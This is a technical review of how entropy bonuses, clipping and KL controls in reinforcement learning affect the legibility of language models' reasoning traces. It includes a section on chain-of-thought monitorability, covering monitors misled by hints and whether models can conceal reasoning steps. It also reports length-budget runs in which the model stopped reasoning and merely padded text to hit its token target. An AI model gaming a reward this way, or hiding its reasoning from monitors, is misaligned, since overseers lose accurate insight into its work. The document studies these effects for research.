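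*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead finds that entropy falls mainly in incorrect rollouts. Park and colleagues also suggest that real rewards lower entropy by suppressing incorrect lines of reasoning. Their evidence is that when they removed the upper clipping limit, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real rewards.

These findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Jin and colleagues removed some of the updates to see which ones cause entropy to fall, whereas Deng and colleagues looked at the text in which it falls. Suppose a model can start a problem by adding or multiplying, and only adding works. Reinforcing the correct solutions makes multiplying less likely, so the model becomes more certain when choosing between them, even though the update came entirely from correct rollouts.

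Failed rollouts can also push entropy in either direction. Penalizing a likely token raises entropy, and penalizing a rare one lowers it. Jin and colleagues' result suggests that the first effect was stronger overall in their runs. The second effect matters more for garbled tokens because it removes them.

### Why an entropy bonus favours nonsense

The simplest remedy for collapse is to reward entropy directly, but entropy does not depend on which tokens receive the probability. Suppose that a model is certain of one token and must give up 1% of its probability:

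| Where the 1% goes | Entropy gained in nats |
|---|---|
| One sensible alternative | 0.056 |
| 100,000 tail tokens, in equal shares | 0.171 |

The first figure is the entropy of choosing between two options with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The second adds 0.01 × log(100,000), or 0.115 nats, for the uncertainty about which tail token will appear. The entropy bonus is therefore about three times as large when the model spreads 1% over nonsense tokens as when it gives that 1% to one useful alternative. A single sensible alternative would need about 4.1% of the probability to produce the same entropy as the nonsense tokens. One of Park and colleagues' proofs uses the general result that, for a fixed probability on the top token, entropy is highest when all the other tokens share the rest equally.

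The reward resists this if nonsense leads to wrong answers. Consider one position where training can set every probability freely, and where the objective is the average advantage plus α times the entropy, with α as the entropy coefficient. The best distribution makes each token's probability proportional to exp(A_k / α). If all 100,000 tail tokens have the same advantage, they together hold half of the probability when their advantage is

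α × log(100,000) ≈ 11.5α

below that of the sensible token. If half of all rollouts succeed, this corresponds to a success rate 5.8α lower. With α at 0.01, the tail would get half of the probability even if each stray token cut the chance of success by 5.8 percentage points. With α at 0.001, stray tokens would have to cost less than 0.6 points. If they cost nothing, any positive coefficient would eventually fill that position with nonsense.

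This calculation shows where training would end up if it ran long enough, and a real run may never get there. In the ordinary policy gradient, the bonus pushes a token's score by

α p_k (−log p_k − H)

This push is tiny for a single tail token because it has p_k as a factor. A plausible alternative with a 1% probability gets about 250,000 times as much push as a tail token with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The bonus would therefore help sensible alternatives first.

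Under the natural policy gradient, by contrast, one step of the bonus multiplies every log-probability by 1 − ηα and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This has exactly the same effect as raising the temperature to 1 / (1 − ηα), which raises the whole tail together. Real training matches neither description exactly, but tokens share parameters, so one change to the network can raise thousands of scores at once. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how quickly a bonus produces nonsense.

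The useful range for the entropy bonus's coefficient can be narrow, and a value that is safe in one set-up may be too high in another. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, while 0.01 caused an entropy explosion. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than their other baselines. In Jin and colleagues' runs, 0.001 eased the entropy collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb continuously in the later stages. A coefficient of −0.001, which penalizes entropy, made the collapse worse.

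Jin and colleagues also measured response diversity as the share of word sequences that did not repeat. Diversity rose and fell with entropy, with an average correlation of 0.88. This doesn't show that the extra variety was useful, because random tokens would also score very well.

### What the other controls do to the tail

Cui and colleagues wanted a more selective remedy. They subtracted the batch averages from each sampled token's log-probability and advantage, then multiplied the two differences to get a covariance for that token. The top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

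They proposed two methods that act on these tokens. Clip-Cov picks a small random sample of tokens with covariances between 1 and 5, about 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest covariances and penalizes any change in their probabilities since the model wrote the rollouts. This penalty applied to 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

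The definition mostly excludes confident choices in successful rollouts from these tokens. The average log-probability is about −H, where H is the entropy, so even a token the model is certain of exceeds the average only by H. With an entropy of 0.37 nats and one success among eight rollouts, the largest possible covariance in the successful rollout is about 0.37 × 2.65, or 0.98, just below Clip-Cov's threshold. A rare token in a failed rollout can easily exceed that threshold, because its log-probability and advantage are both below average, which makes their product positive, and its log-probability can be very far below average.

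This matters for garbled tokens because the reward can penalize them only in failed rollouts. If half of all rollouts succeed, Clip-Cov's range covers tokens in failed rollouts with probabilities between about 0.5% and 25%, and it would exempt some of these from the penalty. A tail token with a probability of one in 100 million has a covariance of about 18, which is above the range, so it is still penalized. KL-Cov has no upper cutoff, so it would select that token first and slow its removal. Neither method reduces how much a successful rollout raises a garbled token's probability.

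These are inferences from the formulas, as are the effects on the tail in the next table.

| Control | What it changes | Expected effect on tail tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Rewards uncertainty at every position | Can raise the whole tail, including tokens the model never sampled |
| Clip-higher | Lets rare tokens in successful rollouts grow faster | Raises only sampled tokens, garbled or not |
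| Clip-Cov | Skips some uncommon tokens, mainly in failed rollouts | Spares moderately rare tokens but still penalizes the extreme tail |
| KL-Cov | Restrains the tokens with the highest covariance | Slows the removal of the extreme tail |
| KL penalty | Pulls probabilities towards the reference model | Pulls the tail back towards its original level, from above or below |
| Higher temperature | Flattens the distribution that the model samples from | Adds stray tokens to rollouts, though training may sharpen the scores in response |

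The covariance formula and the clipping results are proved for simplified models, and experiments confirm their predictions about entropy. The bonus arithmetic is exact for the distributions given. But the theory does not address legibility, and the supporting experiments measured entropy, accuracy and diversity, not how readable the traces were.

The selective methods did achieve higher accuracy. In Cui and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter runs, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 52.2% with KL-Cov and 50.3% with Clip-Cov, compared with 47.2% with clip-higher and 45.8% with ordinary GRPO. Clip-higher helped early on but later became unstable. A KL penalty kept entropy steady but made the model less accurate.

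Even a selective control such as Clip-Cov can fail in a long run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes an AI agent's training run in which Clip-Cov kept entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 nats. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the MATH500 score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

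Those figures don't show whether the text was garbled or endlessly repetitive. But in most updates around the collapse, the rollouts for each problem all earned the same reward, and no token fell within Clip-Cov's range. The identical rewards made every advantage zero, so the reward could no longer correct the text, whatever was wrong with it.

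## Training experiments that measured legibility

Entropy and accuracy logs can't distinguish garbled text from endless repetition, so a person or another model has to read the traces. Few published experiments do this while also changing the sampling temperature or the entropy bonus. The most direct is *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the January 2026 study that produced Carrie's trace. In theory, a high temperature could either increase or reduce garbling. The model samples more stray tokens, which training can reinforce, but if the loss also divides the model's scores by the temperature, the model can sharpen those scores until stray tokens nearly vanish.

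### Temperature and the entropy bonus

The SPAR team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and its 7-billion-parameter version, small Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's output. The team used GRPO in verl, typically with 128 questions per step and 5 rollouts per question. To reduce computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

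The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Big-Math, a larger set that includes GSM8K and harder problems, some from olympiads. Training temperatures ranged from 0.9 to 1.5. Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, scored the readability of the traces from 0 to 100.

| Problems | Training temperature | Entropy coefficient | Garbled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.005 | More and more as training went on |
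| GSM8K | 1.5 | 0 | None or very few |
| GSM8K | 1.3 | 0.005 | None or very few |
| Big-Math | 1.5 | 0 | Some eventually, even when sampling at T = 1 |

On GSM8K, heavy garbling required both the high temperature and the bonus, and accuracy rose or held steady as the garbling grew. Carrie's trace comes from step 188 of a 234-step run with the smaller model. At the usual batch size, that run goes through GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems about four times. The team usually saw few abnormal outputs at lower temperatures.

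In the toy case with 100,000 tail tokens, sampling at T = 1.5 produces 317 stray tokens per 1,000. But the team found little or no garbling at T = 1.5 in the runs without the bonus, even in the training rollouts. Either these models had a much thinner tail than the toy model, or their scores sharpened quickly enough to compensate.

The bonus may also have reinforced garbling more directly than a standard entropy bonus would. A standard bonus adds the average entropy to the training objective, but the team describes summing the entropy over the whole response and adding it to the reward. Suppose all five rollouts for a question are correct, and the bonus adds 0.05 to four of the rewards and 0.10 to the fifth, because that rollout contains garble and the model was less certain how to continue it. Every advantage would be zero without the bonus, but verl's formula now gives the garbled rollout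 an advantage of +1.79, the same as a single correct rollout would get if the other four had failed.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even a tiny bonus can determine which rollouts are reinforced when their rewards are otherwise equal. If the code works as the team describes, training on a group of correct answers could therefore reinforce garble. Summing the entropy also makes the coefficient of 0.005 much stronger than the same value applied to average entropy, so it isn't comparable with the coefficients that Cui and colleagues or Jin and colleagues tested.

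### Garbled tokens that remain at T = 1

For the longer Big-Math run, the team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model at T = 1.5 on about 64,000 problems, with no entropy bonus. They trained a control at T = 1 and then sampled from both models at T = 1. The model trained at T = 1.5 had learned to write occasional nonsense and still answer correctly.

In one of its problems, a park has 4 walnut trees and workers will plant 6 more. The first line of the trace is normal. The second begins with a Chinese word for "except", followed by "Workers will plant 6 more walnut trees today", and the third reads "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting". The answer section is garbled too, with a line that begins "centerX calculation", but it correctly adds 4 and 6 to get 10.

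Most of the nonsense appears where a filler word such as "Next" or "I" would normally go. A sentence can start in many ordinary ways, so the model is probably less certain there than in the middle of a calculation. A wrong word there also does little damage, because the numbers come later.

Sampling at T = 1 doesn't flatten the distribution, so flattening can't explain these tokens. They are also too frequent to be ordinary draws from the tail. The toy model draws one stray token per 1,000 at T = 1, whereas this response has about ten in fewer than 200. Training must have made nonsense tokens much more likely in those positions.

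On problems that the models got wrong, the control's traces were unexpectedly less readable than those of the model trained at T = 1.5. The team suggests that the high-temperature model first sharpened its scores, which made its text cleaner at T = 1, and then slowly learned to tolerate noise and produce more of it. This explanation fits the theory's prediction for verl, which divides by T in the loss, but the team did not test it.

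It is also unclear why the Big-Math run needed no bonus. At the usual batch size, its 64,000 problems take 500 steps, about twice as many as the GSM8K run, so slow drift had more time to build up. Harder problems also produce more groups with both right and wrong answers, and so more nonzero advantages to train on. Either difference might be enough to explain the result, but the runs differ in both, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

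Some nonsense tokens recurred across GSM8K runs with different random seeds. The most common were "Schedulers", "Illuminate", "-ves" and two Chinese fragments, one meaning "does not mean" and the other roughly "protect the body". The overlap may arise because the runs all started from the same model, which makes some unlikely tokens much more likely than others. A token that starts out a hundred times as likely as another gets about a hundred times as many chances of reinforcement in every run. If 100,000 unlikely tokens were all equally likely, random draws would rarely produce the same ones in different runs. The team proposed checking how likely the recurring tokens were in the original model, which would test this explanation.

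### Whether the nonsense did any work

After reading the transcripts, the team concluded that the models had learned to ignore the nonsense. The steps needed for the answer always appeared in plain text between the garbled stretches. Occasionally a strange token replaced meaningful text, such as a name or a phrase introducing the next step, but the solution did not seem to depend on it.

The team also asked the model what its strange tokens meant, and it referred to similar tokens instead of the ones in the question. This is only weak evidence that the tokens had no function, since a model this small might be unable to explain them even if it used them.

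The transcripts show that the plain text is enough to reach the answer, but they can't show that the model relied only on the plain text. Fabien Roger suggested a stronger test to the team, similar to the one Biddulph proposed. The team would train one copy of the original model on the garbled responses and another on the same responses with the garble deleted, then compare their accuracy. They did not run this test. Deleting the garble and letting the trained model continue from the cleaned trace would be easier, but the model's accuracy might fall only because clean text is unfamiliar to it.

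The choice of problems also limits the finding. A small distilled model can solve many grade-school problems in a few readable steps, so any extra computation in the garbled text would help it little. That computation might help more on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

In the SPAR set-up, high-temperature sampling affects every token, including those in the final answer. In Carrie's case, a long run of code fragments and foreign words separates the trace from the sentence that gives the answer. The released models that Jose examined in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* returned to coherent text for their final responses. The SPAR set-up doesn't reproduce that return, and the team recommends it for studying language drift in general, not effects specific to traces.

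### Rewarding distance from the reference model

The SPAR team also gave the KL penalty negative weights, which reward the model for moving away from the reference model, to see whether it would develop useful but unreadable reasoning. They tested weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, both positive and negative.

The penalty adds β(p_ref/p − 1) to a sampled token's advantage, so when β is negative, training pushes probabilities further from the reference model's in whichever direction they have already moved. With β at −0.05, a token that is now twice as likely as in the reference model gets an extra advantage of 0.025, while one that is half as likely loses 0.05.

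The models often stayed accurate but added junk at the end of their responses. In one response, the model correctly added the times for five activities to get 8 hours. It then misread the instruction to put the answer after "####", rewrote its conclusion several times in shorter and stranger forms, and repeated "!$" hundreds of times. In another, it solved a problem about marbles and then repeated the boxed answer over and over. When the team asked why, the model went back over the problem and the required format without explaining the repetition.

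A model can diverge with little risk to its reward by adding junk text after the solution, because this leaves the reasoning intact. Changing the calculation could lose it the reward for a correct answer.

Runs at T = 0.3 often stayed fully legible after two passes through GSM8K, even with a KL weight of −0.05. At that temperature, a token that is 1% as likely as the top token at T = 1 becomes less than one four-millionth as likely. The sampler almost never draws such a token, so training can rarely reinforce it. The team concludes that negative KL pushes the model to diverge and higher-temperature sampling supplies the unusual tokens that let it do so.

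The team also tested how well the models could control their wording. The models usually wrote "determine" somewhere in their traces, so they were told not to, and the team recorded how much less often the word appeared. Models trained with the KL term in both the reward and the loss were slightly more accurate than those with it only in the loss, but worse at avoiding the word. A model that can't leave out a word on request would probably also struggle to conceal a step deliberately, although avoiding one word is a very simple test of that ability.

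### Length budgets

A limit on length could also make traces hard to read, by forcing the model to compress its reasoning. To test this, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on Big-Math with the reward

r = c − α |n_budget − n|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the length of the response in tokens, and α was usually 0.002, as *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* specifies. Missing the budget by 500 tokens therefore costs as much as getting the answer wrong.

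In the first experiment, each prompt gave a budget of either 10 or 500 tokens. After 8,000 examples, the model used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and answered 86.5% of them correctly, compared with 88.8% at the larger budget. It sometimes padded its 500-token responses by inventing a second problem.

The short budget created a strong incentive to guess. A 270-token response lost 0.52 for its length, which left an average reward of about 0.345. A model that guessed within 10 tokens would earn the same average if it were right only 34.5% of the time.

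In a longer run with a budget of 50 tokens, the model had mostly stopped calculating after about 30,000 examples and was adjusting its text to reach exactly 50 tokens. The model was asked how far runner A beats runner B in a 200-metre race if A takes 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds. Its trace was readable throughout but contained no useful reasoning, and it twice wrote "The result is 14 meters". The correct answer is 56 metres, since B runs at 8 metres per second.

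The team then allowed a margin of 50 tokens without penalty and gradually reduced the budgets from 300–500 tokens to 0–200. By the end, responses averaged around 180 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from a peak of 80% to 47%. The text remained generally legible, though not always coherent. None of these runs produced compressed reasoning that was both unreadable and useful.

A commenter on the study, williawa, reported a different experience with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 while training it to forecast events for prediction markets. The traces kept getting shorter, so williawa penalized the model for straying from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens, with a margin of 400, gave normal text. Around 1,000 tokens, the text became strange, and at 1,600 it was complete nonsense. Higher temperatures produced more gibberish, and sooner.

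This evidence is anecdotal because williawa had deleted the logs and could show only one trace. That trace is mostly ordinary English words in sentences that don't connect, with very few stray tokens like those in Carrie's trace. The length rule may have caused the incoherence by making the model write more than it needed to, and temperature may then have sped up the decline.

### Defects that became rarer as entropy fell

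If high entropy encourages garbling, text should become less garbled as entropy falls. Deng and colleagues tracked entropy and garbling in Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained using GRPO with a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95, clip-higher and no KL penalty.

They looked for three kinds of defect in the responses:

- For format violations, they counted the boxed answers and flagged any response with none or more than one.
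- For irrelevant content, they asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct whether the response contained gibberish, excessive repetition of meaningless words or a lot of unrelated material.
- For language mixing, a program searched for Chinese characters.

All three became much rarer in the early stage of training, while entropy fell and accuracy rose quickly. The tokens whose entropy dropped the most included "ornament", "_Response" and "pornography", which are irrelevant to solving math problems. An extended report by the same group, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), also lists "@SuppressWarnings", a Java annotation. Numerals and mathematical symbols became more frequent.

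This doesn't show that lower entropy caused the improvement. The model began without any reasoning training, so it was also learning how to present a solution. The sampler also used a top-p of 0.95, which discarded most of the extreme tail, so the run provides little evidence about training that samples from the full vocabulary.

A second experiment by Deng and colleagues provides better evidence about cause. It uses perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds the tokens of a response on average. One run gave slightly more weight to the advantages of low-perplexity responses, and another favoured high-perplexity ones. The weights were

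1 − 0.01w and 1 + 0.01w

where w is the number of standard deviations by which a response's log-perplexity exceeds the average for its question. A response two standard deviations above average thus kept 98% of its advantage in the first run and got 102% in the second.

Favouring surprising responses in training led to much higher entropy and smaller gains in accuracy. About 7% of test responses from the model trained this way had quality issues, compared with about 3% for the other model. Deng and colleagues tested at T = 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, so chance draws of unlikely tokens can't explain much of the difference, and training must have changed what the models generate.

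The percentages cover defects in general, so it remains unclear how much of the difference is garble. A readable response counts as defective if it has two boxed answers or even one Chinese word that fits the context. The three checks might also miss a single garbled token such as "DataURL".

### Monitorability and entropy

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined whether a monitor can tell from a trace what influenced the answer. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics, programming, science and instruction following, separately and in combination. They then added misleading hints to test questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a wrong answer. A second model read each response and judged whether the hint had affected it.

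Their score, called g-mean², combines two abilities of the monitor:

g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR_without × TNR_with)

TPR measures how reliably the monitor detects hints that changed the answer. The other two terms measure how reliably it avoids false alarms when there was no hint and when the model ignored the hint, respectively.

Suppose a model chooses a certain wrong answer 10% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. The hint accounts for five sixths of the wrong answers chosen with it. If the monitor flags half of all those answers, the true positive rate is 0.5 divided by five sixths, or 0.6. If it correctly clears 95% of responses without a hint and 90% of responses that ignored a hint, the score is 0.6 × √(0.95 × 0.90), or about 0.55.

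In most comparisons, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) with lower entropy scored higher. The correlation reached about −0.82 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so entropy statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in those scores. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model settles into a narrower set of reasoning patterns that are easier to monitor.

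The relationship was not negative everywhere, and RLVR did not always improve monitorability. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone reduced its monitorability score slightly on science questions and substantially on programming. Averaged over both models, training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, but the score then fell 0.04 from that peak.

Every run sampled its rollouts at T = 1, so Xiong and colleagues observed changes in entropy but did not control them. Entropy and monitorability may both have changed because the models were learning something else. In a separate comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues propose that the hard problems gave too few rewards to sharpen the model's distribution. But the model also solved fewer test problems after training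 on hard problems, so it may have learned less.

Even a perfect correlation would not be evidence about legibility, because the monitor's score depends only on whether the trace shows the hint's influence. A garbled trace can score well if it still contains the words "the professor says B", and a fluent trace scores badly if it never mentions the hint.

Xiong and colleagues also found that checkpoints scored higher when they attended more to the prompt and lower when their answers attended more to the reasoning. The hint is in the prompt, so a model might score well by repeating it, even if its stated reasoning had little influence on its answer. The researchers warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

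### Separating learned garble from sampling noise

Because the SPAR team chose the temperature and the bonus, its runs can show that certain settings are enough to garble a small model's text, but not how often the settings used in large training runs do the same.

A fuller experiment would vary both the training temperature and the temperature used to generate the graded traces. The Big-Math comparison includes two training temperatures, but its graded traces were all generated at T = 1. Grading traces from both models at T = 1.5 as well would test the sharpening explanation. If the model trained at T = 1.5 sharpened its scores to cope with noise, it should write much cleaner text at that temperature than the control does.

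Researchers can also remove sampling noise. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), the models generate their traces deterministically, so garbled text can't come from randomly sampling an unlikely token. Other models then read a trace that stops before the answer and try to predict that answer. This tests whether a reader can use the reasoning, which a style score can miss. Carrie's trace might do well on this test because its arithmetic is intact.

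*CLORE* (2026) has three commercial models estimate the percentage of each response that is illegible or irrelevant, then averages their estimates. Averaging reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, but the measure still counts readable digressions along with gibberish.

The effect of training on legibility also depends on the starting model. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correct answers alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points, whereas Deng and colleagues found that defects became rarer. Average legibility scores in the first study were above 90, so training had few defects to remove, while Deng and colleagues started with a model that had not yet learned to present its solutions. An experiment on temperature therefore needs legibility scores from before training as well as a control at T = 1.

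Repeating the deletion test at several points in a long training run would also show whether garbled tokens that start as noise later become part of the model's reasoning.

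## Training experiments that vary the entropy bonus

The SPAR team's heavily garbled GSM8K runs combined an entropy bonus with a high temperature. Other researchers have varied the bonus while sampling at T = 1 or below. They wanted higher accuracy and did not grade readability, so the only evidence of readability in their papers is a few printed examples and passing remarks.

### An entropy explosion within 40 steps

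Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight rollouts per problem at T = 1. They used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation, without a KL penalty. Training was stable with an entropy coefficient of 0.001, but with 0.005, entropy exploded at step 40, after about 640 updates.

On a question from AIME, an American high-school competition, the original model put almost all the probability for its first token on a few sensible openings. The exploded model spread it almost evenly over the vocabulary, with many meaningless tokens among the most likely. If 100 of 100,000 tokens made sense as an opening, sampling from a perfectly even distribution would produce one of them once in 1,000 attempts on average. The original went on to write coherent solution steps, while the exploded model wrote mostly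 meaningless tokens. Examples from the next year's competition showed the same pattern.

In the original model, entropy was high at only a few positions, often at words such as "To", "Once" and "Then" that begin or redirect a line of reasoning. In the exploded model, it was high at nearly every position. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an improbable token makes the text stranger, which leaves the model less certain how to continue and makes another improbable token more likely. A longer trace gives this cycle more chances to start. Ordinary language models show a milder version of this effect. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier measurements in which entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer.

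The chain reaction can't be the whole explanation, because the distribution for the first token was also nearly uniform. That distribution depends only on the prompt and the model's weights, so training must have flattened it. The loss of the reward signal probably contributed. Once every rollout for a problem is garbled and wrong, only the entropy bonus still updates the model on that problem, since these runs had no KL penalty. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving a model whose entropy has exploded a clean, half-finished solution and measuring its entropy at the next token. If entropy stayed high, garbled context would not be needed to sustain it.

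The coefficient at which entropy explodes differs between set-ups. Cui and colleagues found that the same coefficient, 0.005, held entropy steady in Qwen2.5-7B. Jiang and colleagues had also raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28, which by itself tends to increase entropy, so a smaller bonus may have been enough to cause an explosion.

Entropy can also explode at a low sampling temperature. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sampled at T = 0.7 while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a few hundred problems, and a plain bonus still made entropy explode late in the run. A model can flatten its scores to cancel a low temperature, just as it can sharpen them to cancel a high one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also reports that entropy exploded when it was maximized directly and collapsed under GRPO without a bonus.

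### SIREN: fewer tokens, fewer positions and a target

Jiang and colleagues designed a more selective bonus, called SIREN, with three parts.

At each position, SIREN uses a top-p mask to select tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates entropy from them alone. Suppose "weeks" has a probability of 90%, "full" has 9.9%, and all other tokens together have 0.1%. With p at 0.95, only the two words count toward entropy, so spreading probability over nonsense tokens no longer earns a bonus.

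The masked bonus raises the score of "full" and leaves the tail's scores alone, but the tail can still grow a little because the bonus also lowers the score of "weeks", which had dominated the distribution. If the two words' scores moved by equal amounts until the words were equally likely, the tail's share would rise from 0.1% to about 0.17%, far less than in an explosion. A nonsense token that training has already made likely is a bigger concern, because it would pass the mask and could gain from the bonus like any sensible word.

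SIREN uses a peak-entropy mask to apply the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy in each trace, which are typically the starts of sentences and logical connectors. Yang and colleagues likewise report that planning and transition tokens have higher entropy than tokens that carry out a step. *PAEC* (2026) also applies its bonus to selected positions, targeting those likely to affect later reasoning. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) restricts a KL penalty to about 5% of tokens.

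Most of the nonsense the SPAR team found in its Big-Math model was also at sentence starts, probably because a wrong word there does little harm to the answer. So SIREN applies most of its bonus where the reward does the least to discourage garbled tokens, and it relies on the top-p mask to exclude them.

The third part replaces the open-ended bonus with a target. SIREN subtracts this penalty from the objective:

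β (H̄ − H_a)²

Here H̄ is the average masked entropy at the selected positions, H_a is its value at the start of training, and β is the coefficient. The force on entropy is proportional to the distance from the target, so it falls to zero at the target and reverses above it. A plain bonus, by contrast, pushes entropy up at any level.

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the original model solved 21.3% of problems. Training raised this to 44.2% with no bonus, 44.5% with a plain bonus of 0.001, and 46.1% with SIREN. SIREN's advantage was larger when each model answered a question many times and only its most common answer was scored, with accuracies of 48.7% for no bonus, 49.2% for the plain bonus and 54.6% for SIREN. The plain bonus lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points in a smaller Qwen model and 0.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, while SIREN raised it by 0.7 and 1.4 points. Jiang and colleagues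 picked the best checkpoint of each run using the same test problems, which inflates every method's score and makes differences of a fraction of a point hard to trust.

They also removed parts of SIREN to see what each contributed:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full SIREN | 46.1% |
| Without the top-p mask | 43.1% |
| Without the peak-entropy mask | 44.0% |
| Target only, without either mask | 43.6% |
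| Both masks, without the target | 30.6% |

The version without a target used a coefficient lowered to 0.0001 to keep entropy from exploding, but entropy still rose far too high, even though a plain bonus ten times as strong had been stable. In this set-up, therefore, the target kept training stable, but limiting which tokens could gain probability did not. One possible reason is that as the probabilities of the likely tokens even out, SIREN may need more tokens to reach p, and the bonus then spreads probability over this larger set.

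### TRE and the survival of a reasoning chain

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRE* that the plain entropy bonus fails because it shifts probability towards the tail of unlikely tokens, which they call tail leakage. A classic video game has about ten actions, and a random one usually leaves the game playable, but very few of a language model's roughly 150,000 tokens continue a sentence sensibly.

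If the probability of drawing an invalid token is ε at each step, the chance that a trace of n tokens contains none is (1 − ε)^n. The lengths below are limits that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments, and the values of ε are illustrative.

| Invalid share of each draw | 32 tokens | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 96.8% | 59.9% | 0.03% |
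| 1% | 72.5% | 0.6% | practically zero |

This probability equals the chance of a correct solution only if a single invalid token ruins everything after it. The SPAR transcripts show that one often doesn't, since Carrie's trace and the trace for the walnut problem both reached the right answer despite many garbled tokens. The formula is therefore a worst case for accuracy, but it still gives the chance that a trace contains no invalid tokens, however well the model recovers from them.

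To test the argument, Huang and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with different length limits and entropy coefficients. PPO is an older algorithm than GRPO and trains a second network to help estimate advantages. In one task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target value. When responses were limited to 32 tokens, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points compared with no bonus. With a 512-token limit, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% to almost zero.

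The drop grew from 30 to 64 points, but this is weak evidence that damage accumulates with length. The drop can't exceed the score of the model trained without an entropy bonus, and that score was lower at 32 tokens, so even total failure would have produced a smaller drop there.

The smaller coefficients are more informative. Both 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy at the shortest length limits (32 tokens for Countdown and 512 for competition mathematics). In mathematics, every coefficient reduced accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, the gain from 0.0001 had disappeared by 512 tokens. This pattern would be expected if damage accumulated as the model wrote more, but the experiment varied the maximum length, not how much the model wrote.

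TRE, short for Trust Region Entropy, calculates the bonus only among plausible tokens. One version, TRE-K, uses a fixed number of top tokens, and two worked best. The other, TRE-P, uses the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. TRE then multiplies the entropy by

log(vocabulary size) / log(number of tokens in the set)

For a set of two tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, this factor is about 17. An even split between two plausible tokens therefore gets the same bonus as an even spread over the whole vocabulary would get under a plain entropy bonus. If TRE-P's set contains only one token, the bonus is zero.

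The two versions treat a confident model very differently. In the toy case with one sensible token at 99.9%, TRE-P would do nothing, but TRE-K would have to include a tail token as its second candidate and raise that token's probability. A real model's second choice is usually more reasonable than that, but halfway through a word like "babysitting" there may be only one correct continuation. On Countdown, the average probability of the top token fell to about 67% midway through training with TRE-K, whereas with TRE-P it recovered to about 90%. Huang and colleagues attribute TRE-K's instability to its fixed number of candidates.

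With a coefficient of 0.001, the 7-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

| Task | No bonus | Plain bonus | TRE-K | TRE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% | 74.8% | 75.3% |

When Huang and colleagues widened TRE-P's token set from 99% to 99.9% of the probability, the smaller model's Countdown score fell from 67.0% to 65.7%. They attribute the drop to invalid tail tokens entering the set, but they infer this from the score and did not examine which tokens were added.

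TRE has no entropy target, but it remained usable at a coefficient ten times the one at which SIREN became unstable without its target. The set-ups differ in training algorithm, clipping limit and choice of positions, among other things, so it isn't clear which difference made restricting the tokens enough for TRE but not for SIREN.

### An explosion that produced repetition

Too much entropy can make responses longer and more repetitive without filling them with stray tokens. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) describes AEnt, which calculates entropy on a reduced set of tokens and adjusts the entropy bonus coefficient to keep that entropy within a chosen range. When Shen held the coefficient constant instead, entropy rose sharply midway through training and responses became longer. Shen attributes the extra length to repeated reasoning patterns, which did not improve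 the test scores. Accuracy was similar in both runs, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

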